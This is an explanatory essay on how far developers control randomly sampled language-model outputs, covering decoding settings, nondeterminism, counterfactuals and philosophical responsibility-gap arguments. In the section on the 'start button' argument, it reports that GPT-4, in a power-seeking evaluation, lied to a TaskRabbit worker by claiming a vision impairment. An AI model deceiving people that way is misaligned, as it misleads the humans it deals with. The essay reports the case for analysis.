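# Developer control over AI systems whose outputs are randomly sampled

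## How a model's output is sampled and what a developer can set

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it then draws one at random, so asking the same question twice often produces two different answers. The people who trained the model did not choose the particular answer a reader gets, so it is not obvious in what sense they control it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers use the word "control" to mean different things.

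Three parties affect what a model produces. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a service on it, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The user sends it inputs. One company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. An output is whatever the model produces in response to one input, whether that is a text, an image or an action such as a command to another program.

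### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are mostly whole words and otherwise fragments of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and runs them through a long series of calculations. Training has fixed the coefficients in those calculations, which engineers call the model's parameters or weights. At the end stands one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

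$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men" after the words "The study found that", and spread most of the rest over thousands of other tokens.

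Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To draw a token, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 yields A, one between 0.67 and 0.91 yields B, and anything higher yields C, so the token with the lowest score is drawn about one time in eleven.

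Temperature changes the odds without changing the ranking. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a high one shrinks them (the columns may miss 1 by a hundredth through rounding):

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

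A real vocabulary contains many odd tokens. Each is very unlikely, but there are so many that, as Barolo explains, plain random sampling picks one often enough to make the text incoherent. Two common settings limit sampling to the more probable tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p starts with the most probable token and keeps adding the next most probable until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, A and B together reach 0.91, so the software drops C and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, A and B reach only 0.81, so C stays in.

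Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is token A in this example, instead of drawing one at random. Barolo calls it deterministic, which is true in theory, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in an answer can still change the rest of the answer. A developer who wants random draws that someone can repeat can set a seed, the starting value for the formula that computers usually use to produce "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same series of numbers, and if the probabilities are also identical, so is the text. The developer still has to run the model to find out what the draw will be.

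### From one token to a whole run

Once the software has drawn a token, it appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model computes fresh probabilities, the software draws again, and the loop goes on until a special end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

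$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of an exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of 0.9, that exact answer would turn up less than once in a billion draws. But many differently worded answers can say the same thing, and their probabilities add up. A model may be almost certain to name Paris as the capital of France even though no single wording of the reply is likely.

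Agents lengthen the chain. An agent is a model that works on a task through tools: it produces a command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) executes the command and returns the result, and the model continues from there. One complete attempt at a task is a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat a run of K steps as a single string:

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus \bigoplus_{k=1}^{K} (G_k \oplus R_k)$$

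$C_1$ is the opening instruction, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, and $R_k$ is what the tools return. $\oplus$ joins two pieces end to end, and a large $\oplus$ joins the pieces from all the steps in order. Each piece becomes part of the input for all later ones. An unusual token at the start can change the first command, which then returns different results, so the model continues from a different text.

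Bjarnason and his colleagues collected 60,000 runs to see how much this matters in practice. They gave three models, each in two scaffolds, 500 software repair tasks and repeated every task ten times under the same settings. Pairs of runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

One of their cases shows the whole chain. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for the component by name and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the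 task. (The temperature was zero in both, so not even a deliberate draw separated them.)

The differences also show in the totals. In one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent in the other scaffold, where it solved 63.5% on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% all five times. Stronger models can still vary widely between attempts, however. In DeepSWE-preview's scaffold at temperature zero, Devstral-2 gained 24.9 percentage points from having five attempts instead of one, the largest such gain in the study.

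### What a developer can set

Developers first choose the training data. Barolo writes that the more common a pattern is in the data, the more common it becomes in the outputs. Developers choose this data in bulk. Nobody has read all of Dolma, a training collection that the research institute AI2 published in full. It contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl.

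The developer also sets the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. In the first phase, the model predicts the next token of existing texts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people wrote roughly 13,000 such examples. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Training then raises the probability of responses that the second model scores highly. Responses that people dislike become less probable and may become very rare, but they remain possible.

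After training, the developer can still influence a model's output by changing its input. System instructions are text that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. Like all input, they change the probabilities of what comes next. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers building on its GPT-6 models, offers ready-made wording to make a model ask fewer questions or use fewer lists. It also warns that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of these models, can be sensitive to instructions in any file it can access, and that an unclear instruction may make it stop work early. Text that nobody meant as an instruction for the current task can also change the probabilities.

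A developer can also adjust decoding settings, which include temperature, top-k, top-p, the seed, and the rules for when to stop. Constrained decoding is a stricter option. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025) describes how the software keeps track of a required format and at each step allows only the tokens that fit. This determines the format of every output, but the content is still randomly sampled.

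An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. It lowers the rate of bad outputs to the extent that it catches them.

Limits on tools and access apply after sampling and restrict what an output can bring about. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give an example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also runs agents for its customers. Since October 2026, the tool these agents use to open web pages has accepted only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. The model can still request an address that appears only in its own output, but the tool returns an error. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to reduce the risk that an agent leaks data.

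At a later stage still, OpenAI's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developer or user intended) and raise alerts. They work asynchronously, so they don't delay the output.

Last, the developer decides whether to release a model, to whom, and when to withdraw it. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and in September 2026 it gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5.

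### Who holds these settings after release

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can host the model, keeping the weights on computers that it or a partner runs and answering requests over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The division of powers usually looks like this:

| Means of influence | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
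|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer, then anyone who trains the copy further |
| Training objective | Developer | Developer, then anyone who trains the copy further |
| System instructions | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Decoding settings | Developer; deployer on some models | Whoever runs the copy |
| Output filters | Developer; deployer can add more | Whoever runs the copy |
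| Tools and access | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Whoever runs the copy |
| Monitoring | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Release and withdrawal | Developer, at any time | Developer, once |

For the most part, users of a hosted service control only their inputs and the settings the deployer shows them. A user who downloads open weights has more control because they run the model themselves.

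Hosting companies have recently been withdrawing customers' control over decoding settings. In 2025 Gim and Zhong complained that customers could adjust little beyond the temperature and a few other sampling parameters. That August, Anthropic told customers in its *Release Notes* to send Claude Opus 4.1 a temperature or a top-p value but not both. On the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenAI requires deployers to leave out temperature and top-p whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, that is, generates intermediate text before its answer. On GPT-6 Astra, deployers can set how much the model reasons but cannot turn reasoning off. The developer alone therefore controls how outputs are sampled on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, and a deployer cannot choose greedy decoding even if it wants the most consistent answers available.

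The hosting developer keeps other powers that a deployer may hardly notice. Anthropic can ban a single end customer of a deployer if the deployer has identified that customer in its requests. It also puts a watermark, a hidden mark of origin, into the text of some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the sampling settings, and its text may lack the mark if the deployer has changed them, so a deployer can undo something the developer wants in every output. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, add that hosted models can change through silent updates, which give a deployer different outputs even if it has changed nothing.

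A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. Whoever runs a copy sets the temperature and seed, writes the system instructions and can leave out the filters. They can also train the model further, for example with LoRA, which adds small sets of new parameters and trains only those. This costs much less than training the whole model. The developer determined the original probabilities but cannot control how others use or change them, and it cannot recall the copies.

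Even a hosting developer that keeps all these powers does not pick the output. In the three-token example, it can raise the probability of A from 0.67 to 0.87, but as long as the draw is random it cannot say whether the next token will be A. The developer therefore has distribution-level control, the ability to determine how probable each kind of output is without determining which one occurs, but not output-level control, the ability to determine whether a particular output occurs.

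## Why random, unpredictable and uncontrolled are three different things

Someone can control a system even if its outputs are random or nobody can predict them. A process is random if the same input, under the same settings, can lead to different outputs. An output is unpredictable to a person if they cannot work out what it will be from what they know beforehand. It is uncontrolled by a person if they can do nothing to make it what they want.

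Suppose someone loads a die so that it lands on six half the time. Each throw is random and nobody can predict it, but the person who loaded the die chose how often six comes up. Over 1,000 throws, they can expect about 500 sixes.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for poison recipes, but the training fails for one particular wording. With greedy decoding, and ignoring rounding differences, the model gives the same harmful answer to that wording every time. The answer is not random, and anyone can predict it after one run, but the developer has not got the refusal it wanted. The developer could block the answer with a filter or withdraw the model, but it could do the same with a model that samples.

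A system can be deterministic but too complex to predict. Someone who writes a chess program with no random element usually has to run it to find out its next move, especially if it plays better than they do. But they can still make sure every move is legal.

| Case | Random? | Can its maker predict a single result? | What does its maker control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded die | Yes | No | How often each face comes up |
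| Greedy model with one harmful answer | No | Yes, after one run | Not this answer |
| Chess program | No | No | Whether the moves are legal |

A sampled model resembles the loaded die, except that its developer cannot simply choose the odds. Asking the model for particular odds does not work reliably either. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models instructed to choose at random, and many kept choosing the same option. In one test, Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices almost evenly when the instruction was in English but always made the same choice when it was in Chinese.

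### What happens when people turn the randomness off

The usual way to get the same answer every time is to set the temperature to zero. Some hosted models reject this setting, and others accept it but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts and ignores it, as DeepSeek's own documentation states. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, also returns no error for a temperature that OpenAI's reasoning models would reject. A deployer can therefore set the temperature to zero, see no error and still get sampled answers.

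Answers vary even where the temperature setting works. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five hosted models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to zero and top-p to 1, and fixed the seed. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times, in eight tasks that included European history, accounting and college mathematics. They ran the full set once with a few example questions in the prompt and once without.

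If the settings had worked as people expect, all ten runs would have had the same score. On some tasks the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart, and no model was consistent on every task. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of the 100 college mathematics questions, and it never wrote the same text all ten times. It was much more consistent on a task about whether a path leads back to its starting point, where it chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions, although the full text matched on only 46%.

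Atil and colleagues also calculated the best and worst scores possible by luck. For the best score, they counted a question as right if the model got it right in any of the ten runs. For the worst, they counted it as wrong if the model got it wrong in any run. Mixtral's college mathematics score was 75% by the first method and 3% by the second. All five models are now old, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to current ones.

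Longer answers were less stable, which makes sense because every extra token is another chance to diverge. The researchers could only guess at the cause, but one result suggested it was the optimisations that help a hosting company serve many customers quickly. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without those optimisations, its answers no longer varied.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the same prompt can get slightly different scores from a model at different moments. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores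 are computed with very long sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size changes with how busy the server is, so the scores can change too.

These differences are tiny, and they affect greedy decoding only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small rounding difference can put butter first, and the model then writes the rest of the recipe to use butter.

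Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

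The company then rewrote the calculations so that the sums always ran in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, neither of which the company had optimised much.

Random and unpredictable are harder to separate here than they were with the die. The server returns the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same batch, so the process is deterministic from the hosting company's side. But a user cannot see the other requests in the batch and gets different answers to the same prompt for no apparent reason. Whether the system counts as random depends on whether the other users' requests count as part of its input.

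Rounding also affects models that sample on purpose, because it shifts the probabilities they sample from. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is somewhat reassuring for distribution-level control, because if a developer has made a bad output very rare, rounding probably won't make it common. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes measuring the remaining variation as the temperature at which a system free of such disturbances would vary as much as the real one does at a setting of zero.

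Joshi and colleagues think it is a mistake to aim for identical outputs. They argue that a model defines a distribution of outputs, and that a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. They report that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when testers reword the prompts, and that testers miss some abilities if they look only at greedy answers. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote get worse when every line is the same. Testers find rare dangerous answers only by sampling many times. They also warn that once an attacker finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a deterministic system, that prompt will work every time.

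Most of this argument is about testing, and it is convincing there, because one greedy answer per prompt is a poor test of a model that will sample when people use it. It is a weak argument against repeatable calculations. A company can remove the rounding differences and still give every request its own seed, so that outputs vary as much as before and anyone who has the seed can reproduce them. Joshi and colleagues themselves call identical outputs extremely valuable for debugging, but they think it matters more that the distribution of outputs stays the same and that an answer keeps its meaning when its wording changes.

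### Which variation matters, and to whom

Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, ask when random variation should make people trust a system less. They imagine a user who asks an image generator for a grilled cheese. The user doesn't mind if the bread, the cheese and the direction of the cut differ from one image to the next, but does mind if the generator returns a cold sandwich, or two slices of grilled cheese with a kitten between them.

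A company could deal with this by returning the same image every time. Chien and Danks object that users would lose useful variety and might assume the one image they get is the best or only correct answer. The company could instead let users adjust the variation with a single setting, such as temperature, but that would change every kind of variation at once, including what counts as a sandwich and how big it is. Separate settings for each kind of variation would require a lot of trial and error, and could still interact in ways users did not expect.

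Chien and Danks therefore define a stochastic system relative to a person. For a fixed input, its outputs must vary either at or above the level of description that matters given the person's values and request, or in ways beyond the person's knowledge. The type of bread is below the level that matters to this user, and the kitten is above it. The knowledge condition covers a deterministic sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather, because it seems random to an owner who doesn't know that heat affects it. The busy server in the Feynman test seems random to its users for the same reason.

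The definition is harder to apply to a developer. The developer of the image generator would also ignore the bread and worry about the kitten, but its users have different values. The type of bread matters to a bakery that wants to advertise its rye loaf. The developer doesn't know most of its users' purposes, so it cannot identify a level of detail below which variation doesn't matter.

A developer also has to care about rarer events than a user does. Chien and Danks mention a system that produces something unusual once in 10,000 outputs. A user who tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A developer whose system answers a million requests a day should expect about 100 unusual outputs in that time.

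The condition about knowledge shows most clearly why Chien and Danks's definition of "stochastic" cannot serve as a definition of control. Once the robot's owner learns about the heat, the robot is no longer stochastic for the owner, but it still stops on hot days. The owner can now predict the stops and perhaps buy a fan to prevent them. Likewise, the greedy model with the poison recipe is not stochastic for a developer that knows about the recipe, because its answer to that wording never varies. Chien and Danks would still call the model untrustworthy, since they think trustworthiness depends on whether a system's values match the user's. Their definition helps a developer decide which variation is worth removing, but it doesn't tell the developer whether it can get the output it wants.

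### What the model might have produced instead

After a harmful output, people often say that the developer could have prevented it. This is a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened if something had been different. With greedy decoding, and leaving rounding aside, anyone with access to the model can check what a different prompt would have produced by running it, but with sampling, that run shows only one of the possible outputs.

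Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, works out what we can say in that case. A causal model describes which quantities depend on which others. Beckers treats each token as truly random, with probabilities that depend on the whole text before it. Suppose the prompt $x$ led to the output $y$, and we want to know about a different prompt $x^*$. He proves that

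$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have produced $y^*$ if the prompt had been $x^*$, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability of $y^*$ after the prompt $x^*$. The actual output $y$ does not appear on the right, so knowing it does not help us predict what the model would have produced from $x^*$. Unless one output was certain, we can only list the outputs the model might have produced and their probabilities.

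Beckers accepts that computers get their "random" numbers from a seed, so there is a definite fact about what the same number would have produced after a different prompt, but thinks this is the wrong fact to look for. If a program takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" could change if we add "and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", even though the day is irrelevant to the question.

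Much depends on this choice, as a small example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain request in 10% of draws, and one day it gives one. Someone then proposes a different system instruction that makes harmful answers less frequent. System instructions are part of the model's input, so Beckers's result applies to them. For simplicity, suppose one random number between 0 and 1 determines whether the answer is harmful. Under the original instruction, numbers below 0.10 produce the harmful answer.

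If the new rate is 2%, one program might reserve the numbers below 0.02 for the harmful answer. Four fifths of the draws that went wrong before would then have gone well. Another program might reserve the numbers above 0.98, in which case all of them would have gone well. The two programs produce harmful answers equally often, and nobody could tell them apart from their outputs. The table gives the chance that the new instruction would have prevented the harmful answer:

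| Harmful answers under the new instruction | Program using the lowest numbers | Program using the highest numbers | Beckers's fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| 9% | 10% | 100% | 91% |
| 10% (no improvement) | 0% | 100% | 90% |

When the new instruction is much better, all three columns show that it would probably have prevented the harm. When it is no better, the columns differ completely. On Beckers's account, even adding a comma to the instruction would have led to a fresh draw with a 90% chance of a harmless answer. In that sense, the developer "could have prevented" almost any unlikely output by changing almost anything, so this kind of prevention is very weak evidence of control.

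Other researchers avoid this result by building in a preference for outputs close to the actual one. Beckers discusses one such method, by Chatzi and colleagues, which allows a different output only if its probability rose by a larger factor than the actual output's. An instruction that changes no probabilities therefore leaves the output unchanged. The chance of prevention in the bottom row would then be zero, which is closer to how people ordinarily talk about prevention. Beckers considers this preference useful for some purposes and harmful for others, such as finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

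The developer's effect on the rate does not depend on any of this. In 1,000 such draws, the instruction with a 2% rate would lead to about 20 harmful answers instead of 100, and every column of the table is compatible with that. To say flatly that the developer would have prevented a particular output, one has to point to something that makes the output impossible, such as constrained decoding that excludes it or a decision not to release the model. (Beckers leaves changes to the model's own parameters for later work, so his proof does not cover the claim that different training would have prevented an output.)

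### What a fixed seed is good for

A developer that records the seed can reproduce a harmful answer if nothing else in the calculation has changed. Programmers need this to track down a fault, and an auditor can use it to check that an output in the developer's records came from the model.

Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a seed setting for its hosted service but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. Agent runs are even harder to repeat because the seed does not fix what the tools return. For example, a web page may have changed since the first run.

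Fixing the seed also doesn't improve the outputs. Suppose each prompt of a certain kind has a 1% chance of leading to a harmful answer, and the developer tries 100 seeds on 300 test prompts. The chance that a given seed produces no harmful answers in the test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about five of the seeds should pass. If the developer then uses one of these for every request, the system will give the same harmless answer to a test prompt each time. On other prompts of this kind, about 1% of the answers will still be harmful, as with any other seed.

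## The argument that no one controls a sampled output

Some philosophers argue that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it. They call this a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines it as a case in which a machine does something for which no one is responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be. For a language model, the argument has four steps:

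1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they control it.
2. To control an outcome is to be able to settle whether it occurs.
3. A developer cannot settle which output a model samples.
4. So the developer is not responsible for that output.

Responsibility here means moral responsibility for something that has already happened. A responsible person may deserve blame, or may only owe an explanation to the people affected. Courts have their own rules for deciding who has to pay. The same argument seems to show that the deployer and the user are not responsible either, because they also cannot determine which output is sampled.

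### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

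Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the elevator had changed its own parameters. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even in well-built machines.

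Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon (one that selects its own targets) does something that would normally be a war crime. He considers the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself, and rejects all three. He compares designers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. He thinks it would be unfair to hold officers responsible for decisions they did not control, and that we cannot meaningfully blame a machine.

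However, Sparrow does not think that unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. As Himmelreich points out, Sparrow accepts that using a merely unreliable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and that the officer who decides to fire remains responsible.

A language model usually stops learning before its release, so its developer cannot use the elevator manufacturer's excuse that the product kept changing. The developer can instead say that it usually cannot know in advance which output will be sampled. But because the parameters stay the same, it can run the model thousands of times and measure how often it fails, which is harder to do with an elevator that keeps changing. The developer is therefore more like the artillery officer, who doesn't know where a shell will land but may know quite well how widely the shells scatter.

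### Can a developer settle which output occurs?

Premise 3, that a developer cannot settle which output a model samples, is too strong. A developer could fix the seed, run the model, read the output and only then decide whether to send it. But then somebody would have to read every output, which defeats much of the purpose of the system. Matthias makes this point about a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Hospitals would use it where they have no experienced pathologist who could check each result. If the developer instead fixed the seed without reading the output, the output would be settled in advance, but nobody would have chosen it.

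A filter can guarantee that a particular sentence never reaches a user if the developer has put that sentence on a list. It cannot guarantee this for a kind of output, such as poison recipes in any wording, because it may fail to recognise one. A developer can also bypass the model by writing a fixed reply to certain requests. Or it can decide not to run the model, which prevents every output, including the useful ones.

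These measures are mostly better at preventing outputs than at producing them. Himmelreich offers a definition of control that shows why this matters. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur.

Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky success doesn't count. If we treat a model's release as the order, the second condition holds for every output, since there would be no outputs without the release. The first fails for almost every particular output, because the same release could have led to a different output.

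Premise 3 therefore holds only in a narrower form. A developer that samples from a model does not determine which of the remaining outputs occurs. The developer could have determined more of them by accepting a slower or less useful system, so it chose to leave them to chance.

### Control over whether the system runs

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that humans are responsible for what a system does because they have the power to decide whether it runs at all. He imagines a fully automated car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts, so the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots acted on their own, because they carried out a program and could not have started without the button. They also could not refuse once someone had pressed it, whereas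 a person can stay in bed when an alarm clock goes off.

He also considers a program that ignores instructions at random. In his view, this would not be a real refusal either, because a programmer decided beforehand that the program should behave this way. The same reasoning applies to sampling, since someone decided that the outputs should vary.

Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's officer, who could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. He concludes that the officer had enough control to deserve blame.

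An obvious reply is that developers can control whether a system runs without controlling what it then does. One of Calderonio's own examples illustrates this. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, tested whether GPT-4 could gain power and resist being shut down. During the test, the model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The testers suggested hiring a worker through TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether the model was a robot, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had started the run and steered it at several points, but they had not told the model to lie.

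The developers could have prevented the lie by not starting the test. But that would also have prevented every other sentence the model wrote, so their power to start the test gave them no special control over the lie. That power also doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, since both can decide whether to run their models.

It is also unclear who presses the button when the system is a chatbot. Calderonio stresses that pressing the button is the last human decision that contributed to the harm. With a chatbot, that is usually the user's decision to send a prompt. But if someone asks a harmless question and gets dangerous advice, it would be odd to say that they controlled the advice and the developer did not.

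Calderonio claims only that his argument may narrow the responsibility gap, even if it doesn't close it. He also admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the altered car. His argument does show that somebody decided to run the system and can be asked to justify that decision.

### Does control mean settling the outcome?

Himmelreich accepts a demanding definition of control and still thinks commanders have it. He first describes a commander who orders a weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. If the weapon is reliable, the commander controls whether the compound is bombed. Another commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region without radio contact and attack legitimate targets, and the weapon bombs one. This commander does not control whether that particular target is bombed, because in a similar situation the weapon might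 have chosen another target or none.

But the second commander does control whether the weapon is deployed and may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this broader outcome a "probabilistic outcome" and the bombing of this target a "particular outcome". On his view, control over the probabilistic outcome gives the commander control over a risk of harm, which is enough to make the commander a candidate for responsibility.

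However, the broader outcome consists of the weapon being deployed and either bombing some target or bombing none, so it occurs whatever the weapon does. A commander therefore controls this outcome whether he deploys a well-tested weapon or one that bombs villages at random. Telling these cases apart requires considering how likely each kind of bombing is, which Himmelreich's definition doesn't include. A developer usually has more control than Himmelreich's commander, because it can change the size of the risk through training, instructions and filters.

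Three thought experiments help to separate the kinds of control involved. In the first, the maker of the loaded die bets on the next throw and wins. The maker could not determine the result of that throw but did set the odds, and so practically determined the share of sixes in a long series of throws.

Suppose someone finds a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at another person and pulls the trigger. The shooter did not set the odds and can't determine whether the other person dies. They control only whether to expose that person to a one-in-six chance of death. But if the person dies, the shooter can't be excused on the grounds that they didn't control the outcome.

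A final example is an archer who hits the target nine times out of ten. When she hits it, most people would say that she controlled the shot, although a gust of wind could have spoiled it. If she missed and the arrow hit a bystander, they would not say that she controlled where it went, but they would question her decision to shoot with someone standing so close to the target.

| Person | Settles the single outcome? | Sets the odds? | Decides whether to take the risk? |
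|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the loaded die | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person with the revolver | No | No | Yes |
| Archer | No, but usually succeeds | Partly, through practice | Yes |
| Developer of a sampled model | No, for most outputs | Partly, through training and safeguards | Yes, at release |

The archer example shows that premise 2, which says control means settling the outcome, doesn't match ordinary speech. People say someone controls a result if they aim at it and reliably achieve it. By this standard, a developer controls whether its model names Paris as the capital of France. But a rare harmful output is more like the arrow that hits the bystander. This looser definition of control lets the developer take credit for the outputs it wanted, but doesn't show that it controls the ones it tried to avoid. Its control over those consists of its influence on their odds and its decision to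 release the model.

### Does responsibility require control of the result?

The person with the revolver is a problem for the claim that people are responsible only for what they control (premise 1). Himmelreich describes the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control whether this target is bombed.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of this target.

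Himmelreich gives up the last one. To make this easier to accept, he describes a killer with a machine that kills exactly one of two victims at random. The machine kills the first victim. The killer did not control which victim died, but did control whether one of them would. Himmelreich thinks the killer is responsible because of that control, and that we can still condemn the killer as harshly as we want to. In the same way, he holds the commander responsible for taking the risk.

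Other philosophers give up the claim that responsibility always requires control. On tracing theories, a person can be responsible for something beyond their control if it traces back to an earlier action they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian but could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a harmful output would trace back to the developer's decisions about training and release. One can also reject the first claim by adopting a weaker idea of control, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do with their theory of guidance control.

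It makes little practical difference whether we say a developer is responsible for the risk or, through the risk, for the output. Either way, we have to ask whether it was reasonable to take that risk. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber will die without help, and everyone knows the rescue is dangerous. The rescue fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander must explain why the attempt was worth the risk, but may not deserve blame, depending on what the commander knew and on the duties of the job.

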